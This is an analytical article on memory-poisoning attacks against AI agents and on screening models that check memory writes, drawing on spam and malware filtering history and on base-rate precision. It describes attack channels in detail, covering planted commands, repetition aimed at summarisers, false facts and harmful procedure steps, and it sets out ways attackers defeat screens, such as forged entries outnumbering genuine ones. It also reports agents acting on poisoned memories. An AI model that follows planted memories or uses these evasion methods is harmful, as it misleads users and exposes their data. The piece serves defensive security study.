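# What the history of spam and malware filtering predicts for language models that screen agent memory

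## Agent memory, poisoned writes and the models that screen them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read email, search the web, run code or make a payment on someone's behalf. Early agents kept nothing from one session to the next. Many now have a long-term memory, a store of entries outside the model that the agent searches when a task begins and adds to as it works. A memory write stores an entry that the agent can retrieve in later sessions. Much of what agents store comes from web pages, documents and messages written by strangers, so an attacker can write text that an agent may store. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store an entry that serves the attacker when the agent later retrieves it.

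Memory poisoning grew out of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, but a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

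One defence is a screening model, a language model or trained classifier that decides whether to allow each memory write, block it or hold it for review. Spam filters and malware scanners have done a comparable job for decades, against people who studied them and changed their methods to get past them. Most measurements on agent memory date from 2025 and 2026, so spam and malware filtering provide the only long record for judging how well memory screening will work over time. How far that record applies depends on how entries get into memory and what information the screening model has.

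### What the memory holds

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the MPBench test set, divides long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up, so a bad entry there directs the agent's actions rather than just informing them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead files procedures under experience and adds working memory, the scratch space for a single task. All three kinds in the first scheme can be ordinary prose, which matters more for screening than how they are classified.

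### One entry, from web page to action

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example of an attack from start to finish. An agent doing research reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction to memory in its own words. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups. The agent searches its memory, finds the note and sends the data. The note reads like something the agent worked out for itself, because the paraphrase left out the web page it came from.

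*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) splits such an attack into injection, retrieval and use, and measures each stage separately. An attack must succeed at all three stages, so a defender can stop it at any of them. Injection rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 stored the intended false memory from the paper's documents in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted entry in only 15 of 200 cases where the goal was to steer an agent's actions. Once an agent had retrieved the entry, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

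Poisoned text can also change on its way into memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows poison through five memory systems and sorts what arrives in the store into exact copies, transformed versions that keep the meaning, and fragments that keep part of it. It also separates persistence, where the original entry comes back, from propagation, where the agent retrieves the poison, acts on it and then writes a new entry describing what it did. Deleting the original entry does not remove the new one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that weeks may separate storage from action, so a detector that examines a single turn of conversation cannot observe both.

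### Four ways to write, and which of them leave a command

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an entry reaches long-term memory. One is the explicit write, in which the agent saves a particular statement because some text instructs it to. Developers intend this for users, but a language model receives the user's words and a web page's words as one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. A planted command can therefore work as well as a real one. In a variant, the command takes effect only if the user gives a likely reply, such as "yes". Both versions leave a command in the text. Microsoft (2026) found real attempts of this type. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers identified 50 prompts from 31 companies, mostly hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. All of them included instructions to remember the company or treat it as a trusted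 source.

In the standing-policy channel, the system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions to the model) tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the agent decides what qualifies. An attacker doesn't need to give a command, only to write something that looks worth keeping, such as a false company policy or a made-up record of a successful past job. How often this works depends on how freely the agent saves. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents running on the same model. False facts got into memory in 8.33% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.50% on HERMES, which has a far more permissive saving policy.

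Summarising is the third channel. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When it reaches that limit or the session closes, the agent condenses what has happened and stores the summary. Attackers exploit this by repeating a claim across a document, because the summariser treats repetition as a sign of importance. The attack worked in 45.10% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.17% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues class it with the attacks that carry detectable patterns. If the pattern is a command, that is only partly right, because some of their test documents used imperative phrasing while others worked the claim into the natural voice of each passage. A screen can still detect the repetition, but only if it processes the whole document.

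Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. If an attacker has inserted a harmful step into the task, for instance fetching a configuration file from the wrong address, the agent writes that step into the procedure along with the legitimate ones, even though the text contains no instruction to save anything. The agent treats later runs that finish without an error as confirmation, and may build further steps on the harmful one.

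A strong-signal attack is a poisoning attempt whose text contains a recognisable instruction or command. A weak-signal attack reads like an ordinary fact, policy or record of past work. Only the explicit channel requires the attacker to write a command, and all the attempts Microsoft caught used it. That may be because it is the easiest channel to use or because commands are the easiest thing to search for, or both.

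How a screen can intercept these writes depends partly on which component makes them. In some systems the agent's own model calls a memory tool, and each call is a distinct event that a screen can stop. In others a separate memory manager reviews the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the manager runs on its own schedule, after the agent has processed the hostile text.

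### Where a screen can sit

A screen placed before storage usually has the most context about where the text came from. Bhowmik (2026) built one for *The Price of Safety*, a study of the downsides of memory defences when nobody is attacking. It sends each turn of conversation, with the speaker's name, to a language model and blocks the turn if the model labels it suspicious. But a screen at this stage has no information about which question will later retrieve the entry, or what the agent will then do with it.

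The user's question is available at retrieval, but a screen does not necessarily receive it. Bhowmik's retrieval screen received one short extracted entry at a time, without the question or the turn the entry came from. A write-time screen judges each turn once, while a retrieval screen judges an entry, poisoned or legitimate, every time the search returns it. Over the same conversations, screening produced 2,250 verdicts before storage and 7,650 at retrieval.

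*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) argues that screening before storage is suited to checking whether content is dangerous, while screening at retrieval is suited to judging how far to trust an entry compared with everything else that matches. Sometimes the comparison is possible even when the content alone doesn't show whether it is dangerous. One of the paper's poisoned entries gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. It contained no instructions, encoding tricks or odd phrasing, so a filter could detect the error only if it had the right number, which would make the memory unnecessary.

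The last position for a check is just before the agent acts, when it can examine specific details such as a payment's amount and payee or an email's recipient. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack in which a message falsely announces that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends mail to the attacker. The false address looks unremarkable in a stored note, but a check on outgoing mail can compare it with the company directory. A check on actions misses poisoned entries that only bias the agent's advice, because they never lead to a payment or an email.

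A developer can use several positions at once. Torres and colleagues propose combining a policy on what to save, with three levels of strictness, with an optional screen at retrieval. Microsoft (2026) said in June that classifiers in Microsoft 365 Copilot inspect content and remove malicious input before anything enters memory. A further check compares each explicit write with what the user intended, and an audit log records the change. The intent check suits explicit writes well, but the channels in which the agent infers what to save depend more heavily on the classifiers.

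### Scores, thresholds and errors

Wherever a filter sits, it scores how malicious each item looks and flags everything past a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a gate of this kind. Keyword rules run first, a language model examines what the rules leave unclear, and the agent stores only outputs whose trust score clears a threshold. Some screening models, such as Bhowmik's, return only a word, but they still apply an implicit cut-off, which rewording the prompt can shift. A stricter threshold catches more poison but also blocks more legitimate entries.

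The counts below are invented. They show a filter at work on 10,000 memory writes, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious writes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate writes | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All writes | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the filter flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%). The base rate is the share of all items reaching the filter that are malicious (100 of 10,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious (80 of 179, or about 45%). More than half of the flagged items are therefore legitimate, even though the filter flags only 1% of legitimate items. With equal numbers of malicious and legitimate items, the same filter would have a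 precision of about 99%.

### Two histories in brief

The first spam filters used handwritten rules, mostly lists of suspect words and senders. Around the turn of the century, statistical filters that learned from labelled mail which words indicated spam began to replace them, and neural networks later took over much of that work. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers adapted by misspelling the words that filters penalised and adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 spammers began putting the message in an attached image, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam declined after that, though spammers kept inventing new tricks.

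Malware scanners first relied on signatures, which are byte sequences copied from known malicious files. Virus writers responded with programs that altered their own code with each copy, so a fixed sequence no longer matched. Vendors added general rules for suspicious code, then classifiers trained on large collections of good and bad files, and also began monitoring programs as they ran. Biggio and Roli explain that padding a file with code that never executes may mislead a classifier that reads the file but has no effect on one that scores behaviour. For agent memory, the nearest equivalent to monitoring behaviour is a check before the agent acts. The spam and malware industries both kept their older tools alongside the new ones, and the memory gate with keyword rules in front of a language model is layered in the same way.

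### When the past supports a forecast

A pattern from the history of spam and malware filtering supports a forecast about memory screening only if the conditions that produced it also hold for agent memory. Four of these conditions need checking.

How easily an attacker can evade a filter depends partly on whether they can see its verdicts. A spammer can open an email account and see which messages arrive, and a malware author can run the scanner on their own computer. Biggio and Roli describe how an attacker with this feedback can train a substitute for the filter and practise evading it. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the victim's memory. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger's account, but anyone can install an open-source agent and see what it stores.

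How common attacks are affects a filter's precision and how many examples it can learn from. Spam made up most of the world's email for much of the 2000s, but nobody has a comparable figure for memory writes. Microsoft's 50 prompts prove that attempts occur, but there is no total to compare them with, so they can't be turned into a rate. Bhowmik assumes that almost all the traffic an agent handles is benign.

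Labels are also harder to get for memory writes than for spam or malware. Millions of people press a "report spam" button, and malware analysts can run a suspect file and watch what it does. Microsoft notes that memory writes usually happen asynchronously from the conversation, so users can't easily judge them as they occur. Even a user who checks a stored detail may not remember whether it is true.

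The last condition is how much a successful attack earns. Biggio and Roli attribute much of the sophistication of malware and online fraud to an underground economy that makes it easy to profit from attacks. A single spam message earns almost nothing, so spammers have to send many, and filters can count the repeats. A poisoned entry that redirects one company's payments could earn enough to justify weeks of tailoring, while the companies in Microsoft's sample only wanted an assistant to recommend them. An attacker trying to redirect payments would put much more effort into getting past a screen than those companies would.

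## How much poison screening models catch before attackers adapt

Measuring how much a screen's catch rate falls as attackers adapt requires a starting rate. The most detailed one comes from MPBench, a test set that Dash and colleagues published in June 2026. It contains 3,240 attacks in six classes and 2,997 benign examples for counting false alarms. In each attack, the agent does an ordinary job, such as handling email or running a script, and reads material that includes a poisoned passage. Afterwards, a language model compares the agent's memory with what the attacker wanted stored. The researchers then open a new session, ask a related question and check whether the poison affects the response.

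### What agents store without a screen

Both agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, ran on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Attackers planted the entry they wanted in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES, averaged over the attack classes. "Used" in the table means the share of stored entries that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | Signal | Cases | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
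|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 600 | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command triggered by the user's reply | Strong | 600 | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated for the summariser | Strong | 600 | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact or policy | Weak | 600 | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of past success | Weak | 600 | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
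| Harmful step in a procedure | Weak | 240 | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish. For a false fact, that is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. HERMES saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent searches it. None of the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested made nearly as much difference as the choice between these two systems.

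Without a screen, attacks that use commands (strong-signal attacks) succeed more often than weak-signal attacks. On HERMES, strong-signal attacks work from start to finish about 56% of the time and weak-signal attacks about 30%. On OpenClaw, the figures are about 8% and 2%.

### Four detectors and the weak-signal gap

Dash and colleagues then ran four prompt-injection detectors on a mix of these attacks. PIGuard and CommandSans are small trained classifiers, with 86 million and 279 million parameters. DataFilter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task. PromptArmor needs no training because it prompts a general-purpose model, here Llama 3.1 70B, to look for injections. The researchers also retrained the two small classifiers on memory poisoning and adapted PromptArmor to it.

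| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
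| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor did best by a wide margin. DataFilter flagged benign examples more than twice as often as it flagged attacks, so it did worse than random guessing.

The overall detection rates depend on the mix of attacks. Most of the rates fit a sample of about 180 strong-signal and 120 weak-signal attacks, although Dash and colleagues don't report how many of each they used. If every attacker stopped using commands, PromptArmor's rate would fall from 67.67% to 42.50%, even if nobody had studied the filter or tried to evade it. Screening also gives attackers a reason to stop using commands. With PromptArmor in front of HERMES, a strong-signal attack would get past the detector and work about 9% of the time, and a weak-signal attack about 17%. These estimates assume that the attacks PromptArmor misses are as likely to work as the ones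 it catches.

### Is the weakness structural?

Dash and colleagues call the weakness structural, meaning that it doesn't come from the detector's model or training data. Their evidence is that PromptArmor used a 70-billion-parameter model, yet still missed most weak-signal attacks and gained nothing from adaptation. They also argue that a weak-signal attack looks just like legitimate content, so a detector that reads only the text has nothing to find.

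Their own results partly contradict this. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, while its false positive rate rose to only 5.33%. If these attacks were indistinguishable from legitimate text, PIGuard would have flagged both at the same rate. CommandSans caught more attacks of both kinds after retraining and flagged far fewer benign examples. But these gains may not hold against human attackers, because a single Llama model wrote the attacks from fixed templates and the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to those templates.

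After retraining or adaptation, all three detectors caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, even though the largest model was 800 times the size of the smallest. With about 120 attacks, each figure has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the three are effectively equal. This is better support for the structural view, because it looks like a ceiling for detectors that receive only the text.

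Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better. In July 2026, Torres and colleagues tested GhostWriter, an attack delivered through emails and calendar invitations, in 16 scenarios. Each scenario had a directive version, which gives orders, and a descriptive version, which states false facts or makes polite requests. These correspond roughly to strong and weak signals. PromptArmor, this time running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the directive messages and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter caught none of either. The newer model did worse on weak signals than Llama had in MPBench, though the attacks were different.

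Torres and colleagues then asked the same model who had sent each message and what harm could follow from storing it, rather than whether it contained an injection. Most of the descriptive attacks failed. The weakness therefore seems to lie less in language models than in the question and information they are given when used as injection detectors.

### Asking about source and consequences

That second set of questions comes from AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built. They tested it on five published memory systems, each running on four models. With no defence, the GhostWriter attack got its message into memory about 98% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

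Under the loosest of AM-Sentry's three saving policies, a language model judges only whether an entry will be useful. On GPT-5.4-mini, this policy admitted about 97% of the descriptive attacks. Under the middle policy, the model scores an entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and fixed formulas turn those scores into a decision. One formula calculates danger by multiplying scores for the entry's type and how doubtful its origin is. Instructions score 1 for type and facts score 0, so a false fact gets a danger score of 0 whoever sent it. This may help explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of descriptive attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

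Under the strictest policy, the model works through a seven-item checklist. It scores the entry's potential for harm, its effect on sensitive data and the trustworthiness of its source. It also checks whether the entry contradicts other memories, gives instructions, can be verified and has an obvious future use. A bad harm score alone is enough for rejection. Otherwise a weighted average decides, and a second model reviews the scores and source details for signs that the message manipulated the first model. This policy admitted an average of 15% of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 77% on the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

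The retrieval screen can then check entries that pass. A language model reads each entry alongside the user's current question and drops it if it is irrelevant, contains directives, contradicts trusted information or makes unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. When the strictest policy was combined with this screen, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three stronger models, and about 20% did on Llama.

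These are the best results so far against weak signals, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and wrote the 16 scenarios themselves. In a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations, the policy made the agents' answers only slightly less accurate, but the researchers did not report how many legitimate entries it refused. Some of the protection comes from distrusting outsiders, which would do more harm in a job where most useful information comes from clients and suppliers.

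### Comparing an entry with its neighbours

A screen can also use the rest of the memory as evidence. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the problem that an entry may look harmless until a particular question brings it up. Their defence works at retrieval:

1. It fetches several entries related to the user's question, four in the main tests.
2. For each entry separately, the model explains how it would get from that entry to an answer.
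3. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations and measures how far each chain departs from the others.
4. It discards the entries that produced the outliers and keeps their chains as "lessons".
5. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with the stored lessons, and a close match makes the agent reconsider.

*A-MemGuard* claims in its 2026 conference abstract to cut attack success by more than 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage of one test, on an agent for medical records, where the attack's success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. End-to-end success in that test also started at or near 100%, but fell only to 6–36%, depending on the configuration. On a question-answering task, end-to-end success fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. In the worst of four configurations, the defence also lowered the medical agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from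 83.0% to 71.3%.

Wei and colleagues tested a language model that judged memory entries one at a time. On the medical agent, it cut the attacks' success rate at retrieval by more than half, but every attack still ultimately succeeded in three of the four configurations. A detection rate measured on entries can therefore overstate how well a screen protects the agent, because a single poisoned entry that gets through may be enough for an attack to succeed.

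Comparison works only if most of the retrieved entries are unpoisoned, and Wei and colleagues assume that they are. It also needs entries that lead to comparable reasoning, and Torres and colleagues argue that a memory of separate facts doesn't provide them. For example, an agent with only one entry about a colleague's address has nothing to compare it with.

An independent test found a much smaller benefit. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) studies attacks on the process by which an agent turns experience into memory. Some attacks plant content directly or fabricate evidence. Others use only genuine experiences but change their context, which of them the agent keeps, or the order in which it processes them. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time with no defence and 50.6% with an adapted version of A-MemGuard. Nearly all of the improvement came from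 attacks on the order of processing, where the success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. The success rate for directly planted content did not change.

A language model acting as judge reduced average attack success only to 57.5%. MemForm is a hard test for a judge that looks at content, because in three of its five attack types every individual experience is true. But the judge barely helped against planted content either, cutting attack success from 31.7% to 30.7%. The choice of model for the agent mattered more. With no defence and multiple-choice answers, average attack success was 35.2% on Claude Sonnet 5 and 84.0% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, although each model faced a somewhat different set of eligible questions.

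### When trust scores don't separate good from bad

AM-Sentry and A-MemGuard both depend on a threshold, which helps only if poisoned and legitimate entries get different scores. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, from January 2026, describes a case where they did not. Its gate combines a language model's assessment with checks that compare the answer with the correct one in the dataset and look for dangerous code and known poisoning patterns. At retrieval, scores shrink as entries age. The researchers sent 101 queries designed to make a medical agent look up the wrong patient's records.

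With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 entries it screened, including the benign ones, so the memory stayed empty. No entry scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the gate accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Both runs used the same default configuration, so the models, not the threshold, caused the opposite failures.

Adjusting the threshold would not have helped in the Gemini run, because every accepted entry, poisoned or legitimate, scored exactly 1.0, and ageing lowers the scores of both in the same way. The 54 poisoned entries were not subtle, since each contained a kind of instruction that the gate's keyword rules list as suspicious. The gate also had access to correct answers, which a deployed agent would not normally have.

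Both models in this study are well out of date, as are GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B in the A-MemGuard tests. By October, Pan and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. None of the studies used a developer's strongest model as the screen. The gap between Llama and the other models on AM-Sentry suggests that a stronger model might use a checklist better, but it would still need information that the text of an entry may not contain.

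### What released tools check

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, offers a free tool called Agent Memory Guard that inspects everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. It uses rules to look for injection phrases, leaked passwords and personal data, changes to protected fields, entries of unusual size and unusually rapid changes. The tool then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the entry according to the developer's policy. It also keeps snapshots so an operator can restore the memory to an earlier state.

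Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 benign samples on the project's own benchmark. The project curated the attacks by hand. Two of the three misses were access tokens slightly longer than the rule expected, and the third was a large entry just below the size limit. Fifteen benign samples are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a tool that flagged 18% of legitimate entries would still flag none of the 15 about one time in twenty.

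These rules suit strong-signal attacks and tampering. None of them tests whether a plausible statement is true, so the 92.5% detection rate isn't comparable with MPBench's weak-signal figures. Version 0.3.0 adds optional machine-learning detection. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, a release post from the project, reports a 94.2% detection rate with this option, again on the project's own benchmark.

Hindsight, a commercial memory product from Vectorize, screens writes but not reads, according to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*. Its enterprise version can use a language model to find credentials written out in prose, which protects against leaks rather than planted falsehoods. The classifiers and intent check in Microsoft 365 Copilot come closer to full memory screening.

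### Attackers who know the screen

All of these detection rates come from attacks that nobody had adapted to evade the screen being tested. Torres and colleagues state this limit. The OWASP project's rules are public, and its creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, described them as a first layer. When Gudur spoke to Help Net Security in June, the project had planned but not yet run tests with attackers who know the rules.

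A-MemGuard's reliance on a majority has already proved to be a weakness. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes an attack called FARMA, which forges the agent's record of its own reasoning. A forged note might state that the agent has already completed a safety check, so the agent skips it. FARMA adds consistent forgeries until they outnumber the genuine entries, and the comparison then favours the poison. Adding so many forgeries may leave traces outside the text, and *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for them in the metadata of each batch of entries.

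Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, which combines provenance labels with a check for text structured like forged reasoning. A month later, *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested it against an automated attacker that was given only a list of the signals SENTINEL looks for. On every model tested, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. When the attacker used a capable model, it succeeded on its first attempt.

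This is one result about one screen, and it comes from researchers who were proposing a rival defence. It also concerns signals that an attacker can remove by rewording. AM-Sentry's checklist relies partly on who sent a message, which is harder to change than the wording, but nobody has yet tested AM-Sentry against an attacker who knows the checklist.

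## False alarms when poisoned writes are rare

A detection rate measures only the share of poisoned writes that a screen catches. Most writes a deployed screen reads are legitimate, so its value also depends on how often it flags legitimate writes and how many legitimate writes there are for each poisoned one.

### From detection rate to precision

Call the base rate p, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Of all memory writes, a share p × d is both poisoned and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × f is legitimate but flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

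precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easier to use with odds. Before the screen reads an entry, the odds that the entry is poisoned are p to (1 − p), and a flag multiplies those odds by d / f. PromptArmor, the best detector that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 67.67% of attacks and flagged 1% of benign examples, so its flag multiplies the odds by about 68, however rare attacks are.

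Nobody has measured how often memory writes are poisoned, so this example assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000. A million writes would then include 100 poisoned ones, of which the screen would catch about 68 and miss about 32. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 legitimate writes, producing 9,999 false alarms. Precision would be about 0.7%, meaning that about 1 in 150 flagged entries would be poisoned.

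On mail that is half spam, a filter with the same two rates would have a precision of about 98.5%. Real mail is close to that mix: the security company Kaspersky (2026) reported that spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. The table applies PromptArmor's rates to a million items at several base rates.

| Base rate | Malicious items caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
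| 1 in 2 | 338,350 | 5,000 | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,767 | 9,900 | 40.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 677 | 9,990 | 6.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

A legitimate item has the same 1% chance of a false alarm in every row, but the number of poisoned writes caught per false alarm varies.

PromptArmor's 1% false positive rate is uncertain. All the false positive rates that Dash and colleagues report are multiples of 1 in 300, so they probably ran each detector on about 300 benign examples. If so, PromptArmor raised three false alarms, and its true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. If 1 in 10,000 writes were poisoned, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 15,000 for half of its flags to be correct. To demonstrate a rate that low, a researcher would have to test about 44,000 legitimate entries without a false alarm, but MPBench contains only 2,997.

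### Axelsson's argument

Security researchers faced this problem earlier, in intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Its example was a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile.

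A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would fall to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

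The same holds for PromptArmor at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, where perfect detection would raise its precision only from 0.7% to 1%. PIGuard caught only 38.33% of attacks, but its precision would be slightly higher still, at 1.1%, because it flagged only 0.33% of benign examples.

How much precision a detector needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Axelsson assumed that a human security officer would handle the alarms, but found no experiments on how security officers cope with false ones. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. Axelsson then compared published test results with the requirement of 1 false alarm in 100,000 events. The best detectors built on known attack patterns came close to meeting it. Statistical detectors that looked for unusual behaviour produced at least ten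 times as many false alarms as it allowed.

Axelsson's argument applies directly to a screen that holds suspicious memory writes for a person to review. In the worked example, the reviewer would receive 10,067 entries, of which 68 are poisoned. At two minutes each, the review would take about 336 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

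A screen that blocks entries automatically can run at a precision of 0.7% indefinitely, because it has no reviewer to tire out. Whether it should depends on how much harm each wrongly blocked entry does.

### What anyone has counted

Axelsson's base rate was also a guess, and nobody has yet measured what share of memory writes are poisoned. Researchers have instead counted hostile or manipulative text in some of the sources agents read.

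The only count of prompts aimed specifically at memory comes from Microsoft, which found 50 distinct ones in links sent by email. Each could have reached one person or a million, and Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored what the prompts asked for. It traced the practice to free tools that add "Summarize with AI" buttons to websites, so the number of prompts could grow quickly.

The largest count comes from the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in October 2025 data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand and partly in groups. Of these, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, found on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses searched.

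The rate for pages could be higher or lower than the rate for memory writes, so it can't be used in its place. Many of the instructions were not attacks on users. In a slightly larger collection of 15,387, which added results from two other search services, 4,093 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, 3,096 to expose bots, 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and 13 to extract data. Some served more than one purpose. The instructions also rarely worked. When 13 models summarised pages containing them, the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 trials.

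But Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. The search could find only the phrases on its list, and an attacker can plant a false fact or invented policy without using any of them. Of the instructions it found, 99% told the model outright to drop its current task. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the archive's crawler, and the archive doesn't include private email or company documents.

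Their search had a false positive rate low enough to satisfy Axelsson. It wrongly flagged about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, or roughly 1 in 110,000. About 43% of its matches were real, at a base rate of only 8 pages per million. A filter can therefore be fairly precise even when attacks are very rare, if it looks for phrases that legitimate text almost never contains. Strong-signal attacks often contain such phrases, but a screen that tries to catch weak-signal attacks, which don't, has to accept more false alarms.

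Google (2026) searched the same archive, first by phrase, then with its Gemini model, and finally with human reviewers. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers and articles about prompt injection. An agent working for a security team would read a lot of this material. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the figure doesn't show how common they were. The archive also lacks most social media.

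Rates can be far higher where agents write for each other. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from Simula Research Laboratory, counted 506 prompt injections among 22,614 posts and comments (2.2%) over 72 hours in January on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that 18.28% of Moltbook posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious, but this much broader category includes material that a memory screen wouldn't need to stop. Both studies suggest that the rate can change quickly. One actor made 61% of the injection attempts aimed at programming interfaces in the Simula sample, and *When Agents Talk* documents campaigns that produced thousands of posts in minutes.

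If these rates applied unchanged to memory writes, PromptArmor's precision would be about 61% for an agent that read only Moltbook and 0.05% for one that read random web pages. The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 lies between the two, but neither count supports that specific rate. A large, steady supply of spam kept spam filters' precision high even when their false positive rates were mediocre, but memory screens can't rely on poisoned writes being as common.

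### Screening when nobody is attacking

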